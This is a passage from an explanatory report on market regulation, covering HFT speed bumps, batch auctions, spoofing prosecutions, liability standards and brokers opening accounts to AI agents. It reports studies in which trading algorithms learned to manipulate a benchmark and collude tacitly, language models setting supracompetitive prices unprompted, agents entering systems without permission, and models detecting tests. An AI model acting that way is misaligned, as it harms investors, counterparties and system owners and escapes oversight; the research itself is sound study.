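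The French tax raised almost nothing. It exempted market making and covered only firms operating in France, while many HFT firms traded French shares from London. France also introduced a 0.2% tax on purchases of large French companies' shares, but it applied to a buyer's net purchases at the end of the day, so a firm that sold all the shares it had bought that day paid nothing. Colliard and Hoffmann (2017), in *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity*, found that this broader tax reduced trading volume by about 10% and did not improve market quality. Italy also taxed ordinary share purchases from 2013, which makes the effect of its HFT tax hard to isolate.

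### IEX's 350 microseconds

The American exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds by sending it through about 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable. IEX's own systems receive prices from other exchanges without this delay. Some customers' orders have prices tied to the best price elsewhere, and when that price moves, IEX can update them before a fast trader's order gets through the coil. A market maker's cancellation also goes through the coil, so the delay doesn't help with ordinary quotes.

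Regulation NMS protected only quotes that traders could access immediately, and in 2005 the SEC interpreted this as ruling out any intentional delay. In June 2016 the SEC approved IEX as an exchange and changed its interpretation to allow a delay too short to impair fair access. Edwin Hu, an SEC economist, studied IEX's change to exchange status and found no harm to the wider market and some improvement in spreads. A sister exchange of the NYSE copied IEX's delay in 2017 but dropped it in 2019.

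Another exchange, Cboe EDGA, proposed a delay of up to four milliseconds for orders that would trade against a waiting order, and none for cancellations. In the example above, the market maker would win nearly every race. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGA Exchange, Inc.; Order Instituting Proceedings* (2019) opened a formal review, and the SEC rejected the plan in 2020. The objection was that market makers could withdraw a quote just as an investor tried to trade with it. That criticism is fair, because the maximum delay was at least 400 times the typical winning margin in London.

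### Auctions instead of a queue

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose ending the race by replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then match them at a single price. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would gain only if news came in the last 10 microseconds of an interval, or one time in 10,000.

In the auction, if the market maker fails to cancel a stale offer at $10.02 and five firms want the 200 shares, the highest bidder gets them rather than the first firm to respond. Competition pushes the price close to $10.10, so the market maker loses almost nothing.

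A delay of a tenth of a second matters very little to ordinary investors. The harder problem is that an exchange using only auctions would have to compete with others that trade continuously. Exchanges also earn money by selling speed, through co-location and fast data feeds. In Europe, some venues run short auctions alongside continuous trading. The Taiwan Stock Exchange, which had matched orders every five seconds, switched to continuous trading in March 2020. The 17% saving remains an estimate because nobody has tested batch auctions across a whole large market.

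### China's thresholds

In February 2024 the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges barred Lingjun, a fund manager that trades by computer, from trading for three days after it sold 2.57 billion yuan of shares within a minute of the opening. China's national rules on program trading took effect that October, and the exchanges' detailed rules followed in July 2025.

Investors must report their program trading before they begin it. An account counts as high-frequency if it sends at least 300 orders and cancellations in one second, or 20,000 in one day. Reaching either threshold is legal, but it brings more reporting, closer surveillance and possibly higher fees. The exchanges also watch all program traders for patterns such as bursts of orders, rapid cancellations and large trades that move prices quickly.

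The daily threshold averages only 1.4 messages a second over China's four-hour trading day. One of the EU's tests for HFT is roughly comparable, at an average of two messages a second in a single instrument. The Chinese regulator counted about 1,600 high-frequency accounts in June 2024, over 20% fewer than at the start of the year. That drop came before the rules applied, so it reflects the pressure on these firms that spring more than the thresholds.

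### Why regulators didn't ban HFT

Most regulators accepted that fast programs had made trading cheaper. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, studied the NYSE's introduction of automatic quotes in 2003, which reached different stocks at different times. Algorithmic trading increased as a result, and spreads narrowed, mostly for large companies. Banning fast programs in one country would also have sent some trading elsewhere.

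This evidence makes a better case for automation than for the latest gains in speed. Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms competed over microseconds. Trading might cost just as little in a market with the same automation but slightly slower programs.

Critics reply that the liquidity HFT firms provide disappears when investors need it most, as it did in 2010 when many market makers switched off their programs. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, found them partly right. HFT firms generally bought when a single stock fell sharply and sold when one jumped, which steadied the price, but when several stocks moved sharply at once, the firms added to the pressure. MiFID II requires firms that make markets by algorithm to agree in writing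 with the venue to quote for at least half of the trading day. The duty lapses in exceptional circumstances, including volatility extreme enough to halt trading in most instruments, so it offers little protection in a crash.

### The plan to drop Rule 611

On 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 611, the order protection rule, which had pushed the NYSE towards automatic quotes two decades earlier. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) argues that the rule made traders focus on price and speed, forced them to connect to every exchange, and may have discouraged exchanges from trying ways of matching orders other than by price and time.

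Without Rule 611, an exchange could run batch auctions or use a longer delay without having to keep its quotes eligible for protection. But other venues could also ignore its prices, and brokers would have less reason to connect to it. In The TRADE's *SEC eyes market structure shake-up with key Regulation NMS amendments* (2026), Larry Tabb of Bloomberg Intelligence predicts that brokers won't change how they route orders, because they still have a duty to get customers the best execution. That suggests repeal alone would do little to slow the race.

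The comment period closed in August. Jamie Selway, the SEC's director of trading, said in October that a decision would probably come in the first quarter of 2027, after a review of about 1,200 comments, according to the investor newsletter article *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026). Better Markets and five senators oppose repeal. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, also opposes it, but would keep protection only for exchanges above a minimum trading volume, according to Finance Magnates' *The SEC Wants to Scrap a 20-Year Stock Rule*. As of early December 2026, the rule still applies.

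### Slowing down AI agents, or making them pay

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect a similar race between AI agents. They imagine assistants that bargain for their users over things like hotel rooms, and predict "high-frequency negotiation" as users want faster and faster bargaining. They treat the 2010 crash as a warning that a failure among agents could spread to the human economy, and suggest keeping the agents' economy partly separate, possibly with its own currency.

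Other proposals would slow agents directly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction, so that others have time to respond. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a stepwise response to warning signs such as a sudden jump in transactions between agents. The first step would be to raise the costs of the fastest agents or limit their requests, and in the worst case all non-essential activity would be paused.

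A delay is useful only if somebody checks the transactions while they wait. If a company's agents make 20,000 purchases in an eight-hour day, a one-hour delay leaves 2,500 purchases waiting at any time. Staff can't review these individually, but they could notice that the total was ten times its usual level and cancel the whole batch. Limits per agent are easy to avoid by running more copies, so a limit has to apply to the agents' owner.

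Charging a fee per action works best against actions that are each worth little. At one cent per email, sending a million spam messages would cost $10,000, which would put off many senders. The same fee would do little to stop a thief who needs ten emails to trick one company's accountant, since those would cost ten cents in total.

Batch auctions may carry over better. When a popular concert goes on sale, the fastest purchasing agent gets the tickets. If the seller collected requests for an hour and then held an auction or a lottery, speed would bring no advantage. An auction favours rich buyers, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of agent currency to bid with. They admit that a more capable agent might still bid more cleverly, and cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals.

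### When the decision is the danger

Slower trading can help even when the decision to trade is unwise. The mutual fund company's E-mini sale in May 2010 might have done less damage at the slower pace of its earlier sale, because more buyers would have had time to arrive.

But a speed limit, like a trading halt, would help much less if the buyers were using the same model as the sellers. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) models groups of agents built on one underlying model and attributes the danger to what they share. In its mathematical model, dividing the agents into separate groups makes it harder for a failure to spread between groups, but only preventing the failure or removing the shared exposure lowers the minimum level of risk. If 50 funds each decide to sell €100 million of the same bonds, a speed limit stretches the €5 billion sale from an hour to a week, which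 is better, but the funds all still want to sell.

Speed does not matter for some of the worst things an agent might do alone. The agent that entered the Medicare portal needed to find only one way in, so slowing its requests would probably have made no difference.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring how much agency a system has and banning development or deployment above a set level, much as governments limit emissions. This addresses the actual concern more directly than limits on message volume do, but it is harder to enforce. An exchange can count an account's messages in any second, but there is no agreed way to measure how independently an agent acts. The same model may also just answer questions for one customer while running another's purchasing department.

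## Manipulation and collusion by learning algorithms

Rules on trading speed do little to stop a trader from misleading others, since a few well-placed orders can be enough. Market manipulation law covers such conduct, but legislators wrote it with people in mind. In the US especially, a case often depends on the trader's intent.

### Spoofing an order book

Spoofing means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. Suppose a stock has a best buying price of $10.00 and a best selling price of $10.02. A spoofer offers 200 shares at $10.02, then places an order to buy 5,000 shares at $9.99. Everyone can see the large order, but it is unlikely to trade because it is just below the best buying price. Many trading programs treat a surplus of buy orders as a sign that the price is about to rise, so they buy the shares offered at $10.02, including the spoofer's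 200.

The spoofer then cancels the big order and repeats the trick in reverse, with a real order to buy 200 shares at $10.00 and a false one to sell 5,000 at $10.03. She makes $4, the same as an honest market maker earns on 200 shares, but the market maker has to wait for customers and risk trading at a stale price.

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US response to the 2008 financial crisis, banned spoofing in the futures markets. The ban covers any order the trader intends to cancel before it can trade. Under the CFTC's 2013 guidance, *Antidisruptive Practices Authority*, recklessness without that intent does not violate the ban. For stocks, the SEC uses older anti-manipulation rules, which also generally require intent.

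The focus on intent protects honest traders. Market makers cancel most of their orders, and when one withdraws a genuine order for 5,000 shares after bad news, it looks just like a spoof in the records.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since July 2016, also takes the effect of orders into account. An order can count as manipulation if it is likely to give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, unless the trader had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. The regulation specifically covers algorithms whose orders make it harder for others to identify genuine orders. Supervisors can impose fines without proving intent. A companion directive requires member states to treat serious manipulation as a crime, but only when someone commits it intentionally.

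### What the programmers were told

Michael Coscia, a futures trader, was the first person convicted under the American ban on spoofing, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017). The CFTC had already brought its first spoofing case against him and put his gains at about $1.4 million (Mondaq's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission Assesses Penalty in First Spoofing Case*).

Coscia had commissioned two programs that placed a small order on one side of the market and large orders on the other. According to Quimbee's case summary, *United States v. Michael Coscia*, the programs canceled the large orders once a short time had passed, part of a large order had traded, or the small order had traded in full. The second condition was particularly damaging to Coscia's defense, because an honest trader wants an order to trade.

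Coscia argued that his orders were real, that many people had traded against them, and that cancelling is common. The appeal court answered that a trader cancels a lawful order because of something that happens after placing it, whereas a spoofer never wants the order to trade. Jeremiah Park, who wrote the programs, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and help to "pump the market", according to Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*. Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown* (2017) reports that one of the appeal judges called this testimony critical to showing intent. The court upheld the conviction and the three-year prison sentence.

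Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from his parents' house in west London, also used custom software. One program kept several large sell orders a few price steps above the market and moved them whenever the price moved. Another function sent his order to the back of the queue each time somebody else placed one at the same price. Traders normally pay for speed to reach the front of the queue, so this function has no obvious honest use. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement. He was spoofing on the day of the 2010 crash, although researchers doubt that he caused it.

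US prosecutors also charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for Sarao. They dropped the case after his 2019 trial ended in a hung jury. The fact that he wrote the tool did not prove that he shared Sarao's purpose.

### Manipulation that nobody ordered

Azzutti's Hamburg doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation* (2024), distinguishes people who deliberately misuse a trading system, as Coscia and Sarao did, from systems that learn to manipulate on their own. When a system learns to manipulate, there may be no programmer like Jeremiah Park who can testify that the firm asked for a manipulative strategy, because the firm's only instruction was to make money.

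*How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg 2025) reports simulations that tested whether this could happen. Rauterberg, a law professor at Michigan, ran them with colleagues including Michael Wellman, who made the early comparison between trading programs and other autonomous agents. They trained programs to trade in a simulated order book with profit as the only goal. The programs also held a contract whose value depended on the average price of the day's trades.

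The programs learned to trade heavily at a loss to move the day's average price. Suppose a program holds a contract to sell a million shares at that average. It buys 100,000 shares in the market and overpays by 5 cents on each, losing $5,000. If this raises the average by 2 cents, the contract brings in an extra $20,000. Two different training methods led to this kind of behaviour, which makes it less likely to be a quirk of one of them.

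Rauterberg notes that a person who did this deliberately would plausibly have broken the law. He also found that the other traders in the simulated market gained overall, because the program was overpaying them, while the people on the other side of the contracts lost. A supervisor that relied on complaints from traders might therefore take a long time to detect the problem.

### Two speculators who hold back

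Algorithms can also profit by trading less than they would in a competitive market. This is a form of tacit collusion, which keeps prices or profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated a market to see whether learning algorithms would do this.

A new asset trades in each period, and in the basic version two speculators know its true value. A market maker sets the price, a "noise" trader buys or sells at random, and a group of slow investors ignores news and trades against any move away from the asset's usual price. At the end of the period the true value becomes public and the speculators collect their profits.

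For example, suppose the asset is worth $1.20 more than usual, and every 1,000 shares that the speculators buy raise its price by 10 cents:

| Shares the two speculators buy | Rise in price | Their profits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 and 4,000 | 80 cents | $1,600 and $1,600 |
| 3,000 and 3,000 | 60 cents | $1,800 and $1,800 |
| 4,000 and 3,000 | 70 cents | $2,000 and $1,500 |

Two rivals who care only about today's profit will each buy 4,000 shares. In a cartel, each would buy 3,000, but either could then earn $200 more by secretly buying 4,000. Human cartels usually need to communicate to prevent this.

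Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of scores, one for every combination of a situation and a trade size. A situation consists of the last price, the last true value and the current true value, and there are 15 possible trade sizes. The program usually chooses the size with the highest score, but sometimes picks one at random, and it does this less and less often as training goes on. After each trade it updates one score:

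new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best score in the next situation)

The 0.95 makes future profits count almost as much as present ones. Neither program can see the other's trades or send it messages. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and ended a run only when no program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

### Punishment through the price

When there was little random trading, the programs earned about 10% more than competitive speculators would. In the example above, that means a profit of about $1,750 each, three-quarters of the way from the competitive profit to the cartel's.

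The programs had learned to trade cautiously after a moderate price move and heavily after a large one, which economists call a price-trigger strategy. A speculator that buys too much earns more for one period but also pushes the price up, and the heavy trading that follows reduces both speculators' profits.

Early in training, when the programs choose mostly at random, large trades get the highest scores. Once both programs trade heavily, profits fall and so do those scores. Through occasional experiments, the programs then learn that trading cautiously after a moderate price move earns more. If both trade cautiously, the next price move is also moderate, which reinforces the pattern.

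To check the explanation, the researchers forced one program to trade too much for a single period. In the next period both programs traded heavily and lost profit, but one period later the reaction was much weaker. When the researchers took the last price out of the programs' tables, the extra profit fell to zero. This is persuasive evidence that the programs used the price to police each other, even though their code contains no reference to a rival.

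### Collusion from bad luck

When there is a lot of random trading, the last price reveals little about what the other speculator did, so a price-trigger strategy can't work. The programs still earned extra profits. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of the price-trigger strategy.

Suppose a large trade has a score of 1,000 and a smaller one has 998. The large trade earns 50 on average, but random trading can add or subtract 350. After a lucky profit of 400, the formula raises the large trade's score to 1,003.5. The program keeps using that trade, and ordinary results bring the score back down to about 1,000. After an unlucky loss of 300, the score falls to 996.5. The program switches to the smaller trade and rarely goes back, so the large trade's score usually stays too low. This error affects large trades most because random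 price moves change their profits most.

If both programs have this bias, both trade cautiously and earn more than they would in competition. In this market, too, the researchers forced one program to trade more. It earned a higher profit and the other program did not react, so the first program had been trading cautiously only because of its own mistaken scores.

Extra profits were highest when random trading was very light or very heavy, and lower in between. Whatever the cause, more collusion meant a less liquid market and less accurate prices. In the example, accuracy suffers because the price reflects only 60 cents of the $1.20 of news when the speculators act as a cartel, compared with 80 cents when they compete.

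In the Wharton interview *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein says that when there is little random trading, colluding algorithms profit mainly from slow investors, such as small investors who bet that recent price moves will reverse. In very noisy markets, they profit mainly from noise traders. He and Dou add that the algorithms don't have to be identical to collude, although similarity helps.

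Dou and colleagues warn that limiting what trading algorithms can remember could backfire as a remedy, because a simpler program may be less able to punish a rival but more likely to stop making large trades after bad luck. Adding competitors is more promising, since the extra profits generally shrank as the researchers raised the number of speculators from two to nine.

### Agents that plan

Basic Q-learning reacts to past results. *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein's paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum in Sintra, describes a follow-up in which programs that could also plan ahead learned to exaggerate price moves. Suppose good news raises a share's true value from $10.00 to $10.50. The programs buy together and push the price to $11.00, and investors who buy whatever has been rising join in. The programs then sell to these investors while the price falls back to $10.50.

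*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) explains why colluding to inflate a bubble is harder than ordinary collusion. Once a bubble is large, each speculator wants to sell before the others. If one speculator spoils the plan early, no large bubble forms, so the others have little to punish it with. The paper's planning programs overcame both problems without communicating, provided that enough investors were chasing price trends.

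Learning algorithms don't always make bubbles worse. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, describe related simulations in which programs that traded against mispricing sometimes failed to coordinate, which steadied prices, and sometimes learned to ride the bubble together. They conclude that harmful coordination can arise among agents that nobody told to coordinate, so a review of intent won't find it.

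### From simulated markets to real ones

Goldstein argues that results from these experiments carry over to real markets better than results from experiments on people, because people may behave differently in a laboratory, while an algorithm does not detect whether it is in one. This holds for an algorithm that is only a table of scores, but less so for language models, some of which can tell when they are being tested.

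A bigger problem is that the simulated market differs from real ones. In the simulation, the true value is revealed after every period, so each trade gets a clear score, while the value of a real share may stay in dispute for years. The programs also needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle down. At one period a second, that is more than three years of US trading days at the low end and over 8,000 years at the high end. Real markets would change long before the programs settled down.

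Firms can shorten this by training programs in simulations before using them, as Dou and colleagues note hedge funds do. But each firm would train its program separately, against simulated rivals, and programs that have not trained together might not have learned how to respond to each other's punishments. The learning bias seems more likely to persist, because each program can acquire it alone.

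The number of rivals also matters. *The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) analyses a market with very many small AI traders who have no private information and learn only from prices. As more of them adopt the same strategy, each one's profit shrinks towards zero. Collusion is therefore a worry mainly where a few firms dominate, as in London, where a handful of firms win most of the speed races.

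The type of AI also matters. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares Q-learning programs and language models in the same simulation, in which investors decide whether to pull their money out of a fund. The Q-learning programs coordinated closely but were prone to runs. The language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict. Evidence that Q-learning programs collude therefore doesn't show that a trading agent built on a language model will.

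No public case has shown that trading algorithms learned on their own to collude in or manipulate a real financial market. This is weak reassurance, because researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, as Goldstein points out. The closest real-world evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany. Stephanie Assad and her co-authors found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose after both seemed to have adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. They inferred which stations used the software from how prices changed, and they could not tell whether the software had learned to collude.

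On balance, the simulations show that a firm can't assume its algorithm will obey the law just because nobody told it to do otherwise. They provide much less evidence about how often algorithms break the law without being told to.

### Replacing intent

Prosecutors can still use intent in some cases. If a firm's compliance staff notice that its program is moving a benchmark, and the firm lets it continue because it is profitable, that decision is some evidence of intent. Such evidence is missing for the period before anybody notices, and in cases where nobody looks.

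US futures law already has alternatives to intent. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Dodd Frank Disruptive Trading Provisions* (2013) sets out the three bans that Congress put in the same section:

| Conduct | What the CFTC must show about the trader's state of mind |
| --- | --- |
| Buying above the lowest offer or selling below the highest bid | Nothing |
| Disrupting orderly trading around the close | At least recklessness |
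| Spoofing | Intent to cancel |

**Liability by effect.** Azzutti proposes defining manipulation by its harm, which would go further than the EU's present rule. This would work well against a program that learned to move a benchmark, since a supervisor could show that the trades lost money and the price moved. It could also catch a program that learned to spoof. A single cancelled order would prove nothing, but supervisors could look through thousands of orders for the pattern in Coscia's records, where the small orders often traded and the large ones almost never did.

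Banning the effect works badly against collusion, because the law would have to set how much firms trade. No order in the simulated market misleads anybody, and each speculator just buys 3,000 shares when it might have bought 4,000. In the Bloomberg column *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) asks how there can be collusion without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. He is right that a firm that trades cautiously has not obviously done anything wrong. But investors get equally bad prices whether or not there was any agreement or intent, which is a reason to change how the market works even if nobody deserves a fine.

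Under a negligence standard, a firm would be liable if it failed to take reasonable care in designing, testing or supervising its algorithm. Senator Mark Warner's FAIRR Act, a US bill introduced in December 2023, would have held people responsible for breaches of securities law by the AI they deployed, unless they had taken "reasonable steps" to prevent the breaches. Rauterberg describes this as negligence in effect. The bill lapsed.

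A negligence standard is well suited to benchmark manipulation because a firm can test for it. The firm could run its program twice in the same simulated market, once with a contract tied to the benchmark and once without. If the program trades far more heavily with the contract, the firm has been warned that it may manipulate the benchmark. The FCA found that some firms checked for abuse only after their algorithms had traded, which suggests that a duty to test beforehand would change behaviour. But a firm that tests its program alone may not detect price-trigger collusion, because that depends on other firms' programs.

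Under strict liability, a firm would be liable however careful it had been. The supervisor would not have to argue about what the firm should have foreseen, and the firm would have a reason to look for problems that no rule mentions. But the law would still have to define the forbidden act. That is easy for buying above the lowest offer, which can be defined without reference to anyone's state of mind. It is harder for spoofing, because a cancelled order is legal unless the trader intended to cancel it from the start. Strict liability for spoofing would need a new definition, perhaps based on how rarely a firm's large orders trade, and spoofers would then adjust their orders to fall just outside it. Honest market makers might also quote less to avoid liability.

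Supervisors could watch for harmful patterns in markets and act on them without first finding anyone at fault. Azzutti recommends surveillance across all EU markets and a central data platform, which the EU lacks. Rauterberg expects a shift from severe punishment of individuals towards milder measures that apply to more kinds of conduct.

In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that market makers in most of the Nasdaq stocks they studied almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept spreads at 25 cents or more. Many of the market makers abandoned the habit soon after the findings became public, before the US Justice Department brought a case. That case relied partly on recordings of traders' phone calls, and learning algorithms would leave no such recordings.

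Surveillance is therefore the best available response to collusion, as long as supervisors can do something other than punish, such as asking a firm to retrain its program or making it easier for new competitors to enter. For manipulation, a negligence standard with a required set of tests looks strongest, and Azzutti's layered scheme would keep criminal penalties alongside administrative ones. Regulators could then impose fines without needing a witness like Jeremiah Park, the programmer who testified about Coscia's instructions, and people who give such instructions could still go to prison.

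### Agents with no instruction to do harm

Much of the law outside finance also depends on a person's state of mind. Fraud usually requires a person who knows that a statement is false, and American computer crime law generally requires intentional access without permission. If a company tells its AI agent to collect information and the agent breaks into a server, prosecutors may find nobody who intended the break-in.

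Strict liability fits this example well, because a legislature can define entering a system without permission without mentioning anyone's intent. The server's owner would only have to show that the agent got in. The same goes for deleting another company's files or spending money from an account the agent has no right to use.

Misleading statements are closer to spoofing, since a statement can be wrong for innocent reasons. Negligence is the better standard for them, and courts already use it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its website's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares. The tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and did not consider what the chatbot meant.

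Agents that set prices raise the same difficulty as the simulated speculators, because the main US ban on price-fixing requires an agreement. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments in which language models setting prices for competing sellers quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. This suggests a negligence rule could be more effective here than in trading, because a seller can test different instructions and avoid those that lead to high prices. But sellers have little reason to do so when high prices are profitable, so a competition authority would have to run the tests or require them.

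Language models also leave evidence that a table of scores does not. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) distinguishes programs that maximise an explicit objective from language-model agents, whose behaviour also depends on instructions and tools. The instructions are usually in plain words, so an investigator can read what the company asked for, much as the jury heard what Coscia had asked of Park. The model's account of its reasons is less reliable evidence, and a company that wants deniability can write an innocent instruction such as "get the best price you can".

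## Legal responsibility for an automated order

A trading firm that gave its program an innocent instruction may avoid a spoofing charge, but it is still responsible for the orders the program sent. A program can't pay a fine or lose a licence, so supervisors require a licensed firm to test, limit and record algorithmic trading, whoever wrote the code. This works only if the right firms need licences, and the EU and the US disagree about which firms those are.

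### Which traders need a licence

Under MiFID II, a company that trades only its own money, such as a furniture maker investing spare cash in shares, usually needs no authorisation as an investment firm. This exemption does not cover companies that use high-frequency techniques, so a high-frequency trading firm needs authorisation even if it has no customers. It must hold at least €750,000 of capital, satisfy its supervisor that its managers are suitable, and open its records to inspection.

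US law requires dealers to register with the SEC, but "traders", who buy and sell for themselves without making it a regular business, don't have to. Some unregistered firms were doing much the same work as market makers, and in February 2024 the SEC adopted a rule to make them register. A firm with at least $50 million in assets would have counted as a dealer if it regularly quoted near the best price on both sides of the market, or earned most of its revenue from spreads and exchange rebates. The SEC expected the rule to affect up to 43 firms.

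Groups representing private funds and crypto firms sued, and in November 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down. He held that the SEC had exceeded its powers by removing a long-standing distinction between traders and dealers. The SEC dropped its appeal in February 2025.

This leaves a fairly small gap for stocks. Many of the largest HFT firms have registered anyway, and an unregistered firm's orders still reach an exchange through a broker that has to check them. But SEC examiners can't routinely inspect an unregistered trading firm or make it hold capital, so they depend on its broker to notice trouble. The judge was interpreting the existing statute, so Congress could still require these firms to register.

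### One faulty order, four companies

Suppose a hedge fund in Singapore, which is not an EU investment firm, rents a trading program from a software vendor. The fund has direct electronic access to the Amsterdam exchange through a Dutch broker's membership. It wants to sell 10,000 shares at about €40, but a fault in the program sells 500,000 at an average of €38. The fund then has to buy back 490,000 shares at €40 and loses €980,000.

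| Company | Duty under EU trading rules | What it could lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fund | Must not manipulate the market, but has no testing duties of its own | The €980,000 |
| Software vendor | None | Whatever its contract with the fund allows |
| Broker | Must apply its own controls and ensure that the fund meets the rules | Whatever the fund can't pay, plus a possible fine |
| Exchange | Must be able to stop the fund's orders without stopping the broker's other clients | A possible fine if its own controls failed |

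If the fund has only €300,000 at the broker, the broker must still complete the trades and may lose the other €680,000. This risk gives the broker a strong reason to choose its clients carefully, and RTS 6 also requires it to assess them before giving them access. The fund can sue the vendor, but software contracts often cap damages at about a year's fees.

If the fund were an authorised EU firm, its own supervisor would hold it to RTS 6 as well. The broker would remain responsible, according to ESMA (2026), so both firms would answer for the same order, and a supervisor wouldn't have to decide which of them was in control.

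If the Dutch broker rents the program itself, ESMA's briefing makes the broker "fully and solely responsible" for meeting the trading rules. If the vendor runs the program on its own servers and the broker can't test everything, the broker may rely on the vendor's contractual promise to comply, but it is still responsible to the supervisor if that promise is false. The contract should also let the broker suspend the program without the vendor's consent. Even a firm that outsources its whole risk management department must keep someone in-house who helps set the pre-trade limits.

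ESMA applies the same reasoning when one company's algorithm generates an order and another executes it. It treats the executing firm as trading algorithmically. If only one of the two is an EU investment firm, that firm is responsible, so an EU supervisor does not have to pursue a software company on another continent.

A drawback of this approach is that if 40 firms rent the same faulty program, each must test it separately, and no trading supervisor can order the vendor to repair it. The EU's resilience law, DORA, gives authorities direct oversight only of suppliers they have designated as critical.

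### Managers who answer by name

UK regulators can also hold individuals responsible through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and reached most other financial firms in 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of what he or she is responsible for. When the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine the manager if it shows that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Firms must also certify every year that the people who approve trading algorithms are fit for the job.

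Outsourcing doesn't protect managers either. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that a sister company had built, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023 because he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised this supplier properly.

Reasonable steps are harder to define for a model that can respond differently to the same input. A manager who had tested the model widely, capped its orders and had staff watch it would probably avoid a personal fine even if it caused a crash. The firm would have a much weaker defence, because it must have effective controls however careful its managers were.

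### Why a click doesn't change the rules

Under ESMA's reading of MiFID II, a trader who clicks to approve a program's order is still trading algorithmically. Some firms disagree because the definition refers to limited or no human intervention, but ESMA replies that software still chose the price or size. An order falls outside the definition only if people determine every parameter.

The strict reading is sensible, because otherwise a firm could avoid the testing rules by employing someone to approve the program's orders with a click. If a program proposed 600 orders an hour, the trader would have six seconds for each, hardly enough time to find a fault in the program's reasoning. A firm would also gain little by trading entirely by hand, because ESMA expects such firms to have some controls against mistaken orders too.

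Breeden said in her June speech that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent is "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated accountability frameworks may be necessary.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, is compatible with this view because it doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. The article requires confirmation by two people only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, Article 14 faces postponement and doesn't cover AI-based trading.

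HFT firms have worked in roughly this way for years. Nobody approves their orders one at a time, but staff monitor the programs and can shut them down, and the firm is responsible for the result. When an automated system fails, blame can fall on the last person to touch it, even if they barely controlled it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". In the Citigroup case, a trader made the original error and dismissed the warnings, but the regulators fined the bank because its controls let him do it.

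### Brokers open accounts to agents

Small investors have long been able to automate their trading by writing or renting a program. In 2026 brokers began to let them connect general-purpose AI assistants to their accounts. In May, Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, announced a separate account for AI agents, which can use only the money the customer deposits there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). The customer can tell the agent to build a diversified portfolio from scratch.

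*Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) reports that at least 50,000 of Robinhood's roughly 14 million active users had shown interest in its accounts for AI agents within a month of their release. ThinkMarkets, IG Group and eToro have opened their platforms to AI in similar ways. Robinhood told Adoni that customers are "solely responsible" for how their agents are built and for what the agents do. Sophie Gerber, who runs a regulatory reporting company, agrees that whoever gives an agent permission to trade is responsible for its actions.

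That is a fair way to divide trading losses between customer and broker. An investor who picks a bad stock can't normally recover the loss from her broker, and it should make little difference that she let an agent pick it. But their contract can't cancel the broker's duties to the rest of the market. A faulty agent that sends an absurd order can hurt investors who never agreed to Robinhood's terms, so the broker that sends the order to an exchange must still check it.

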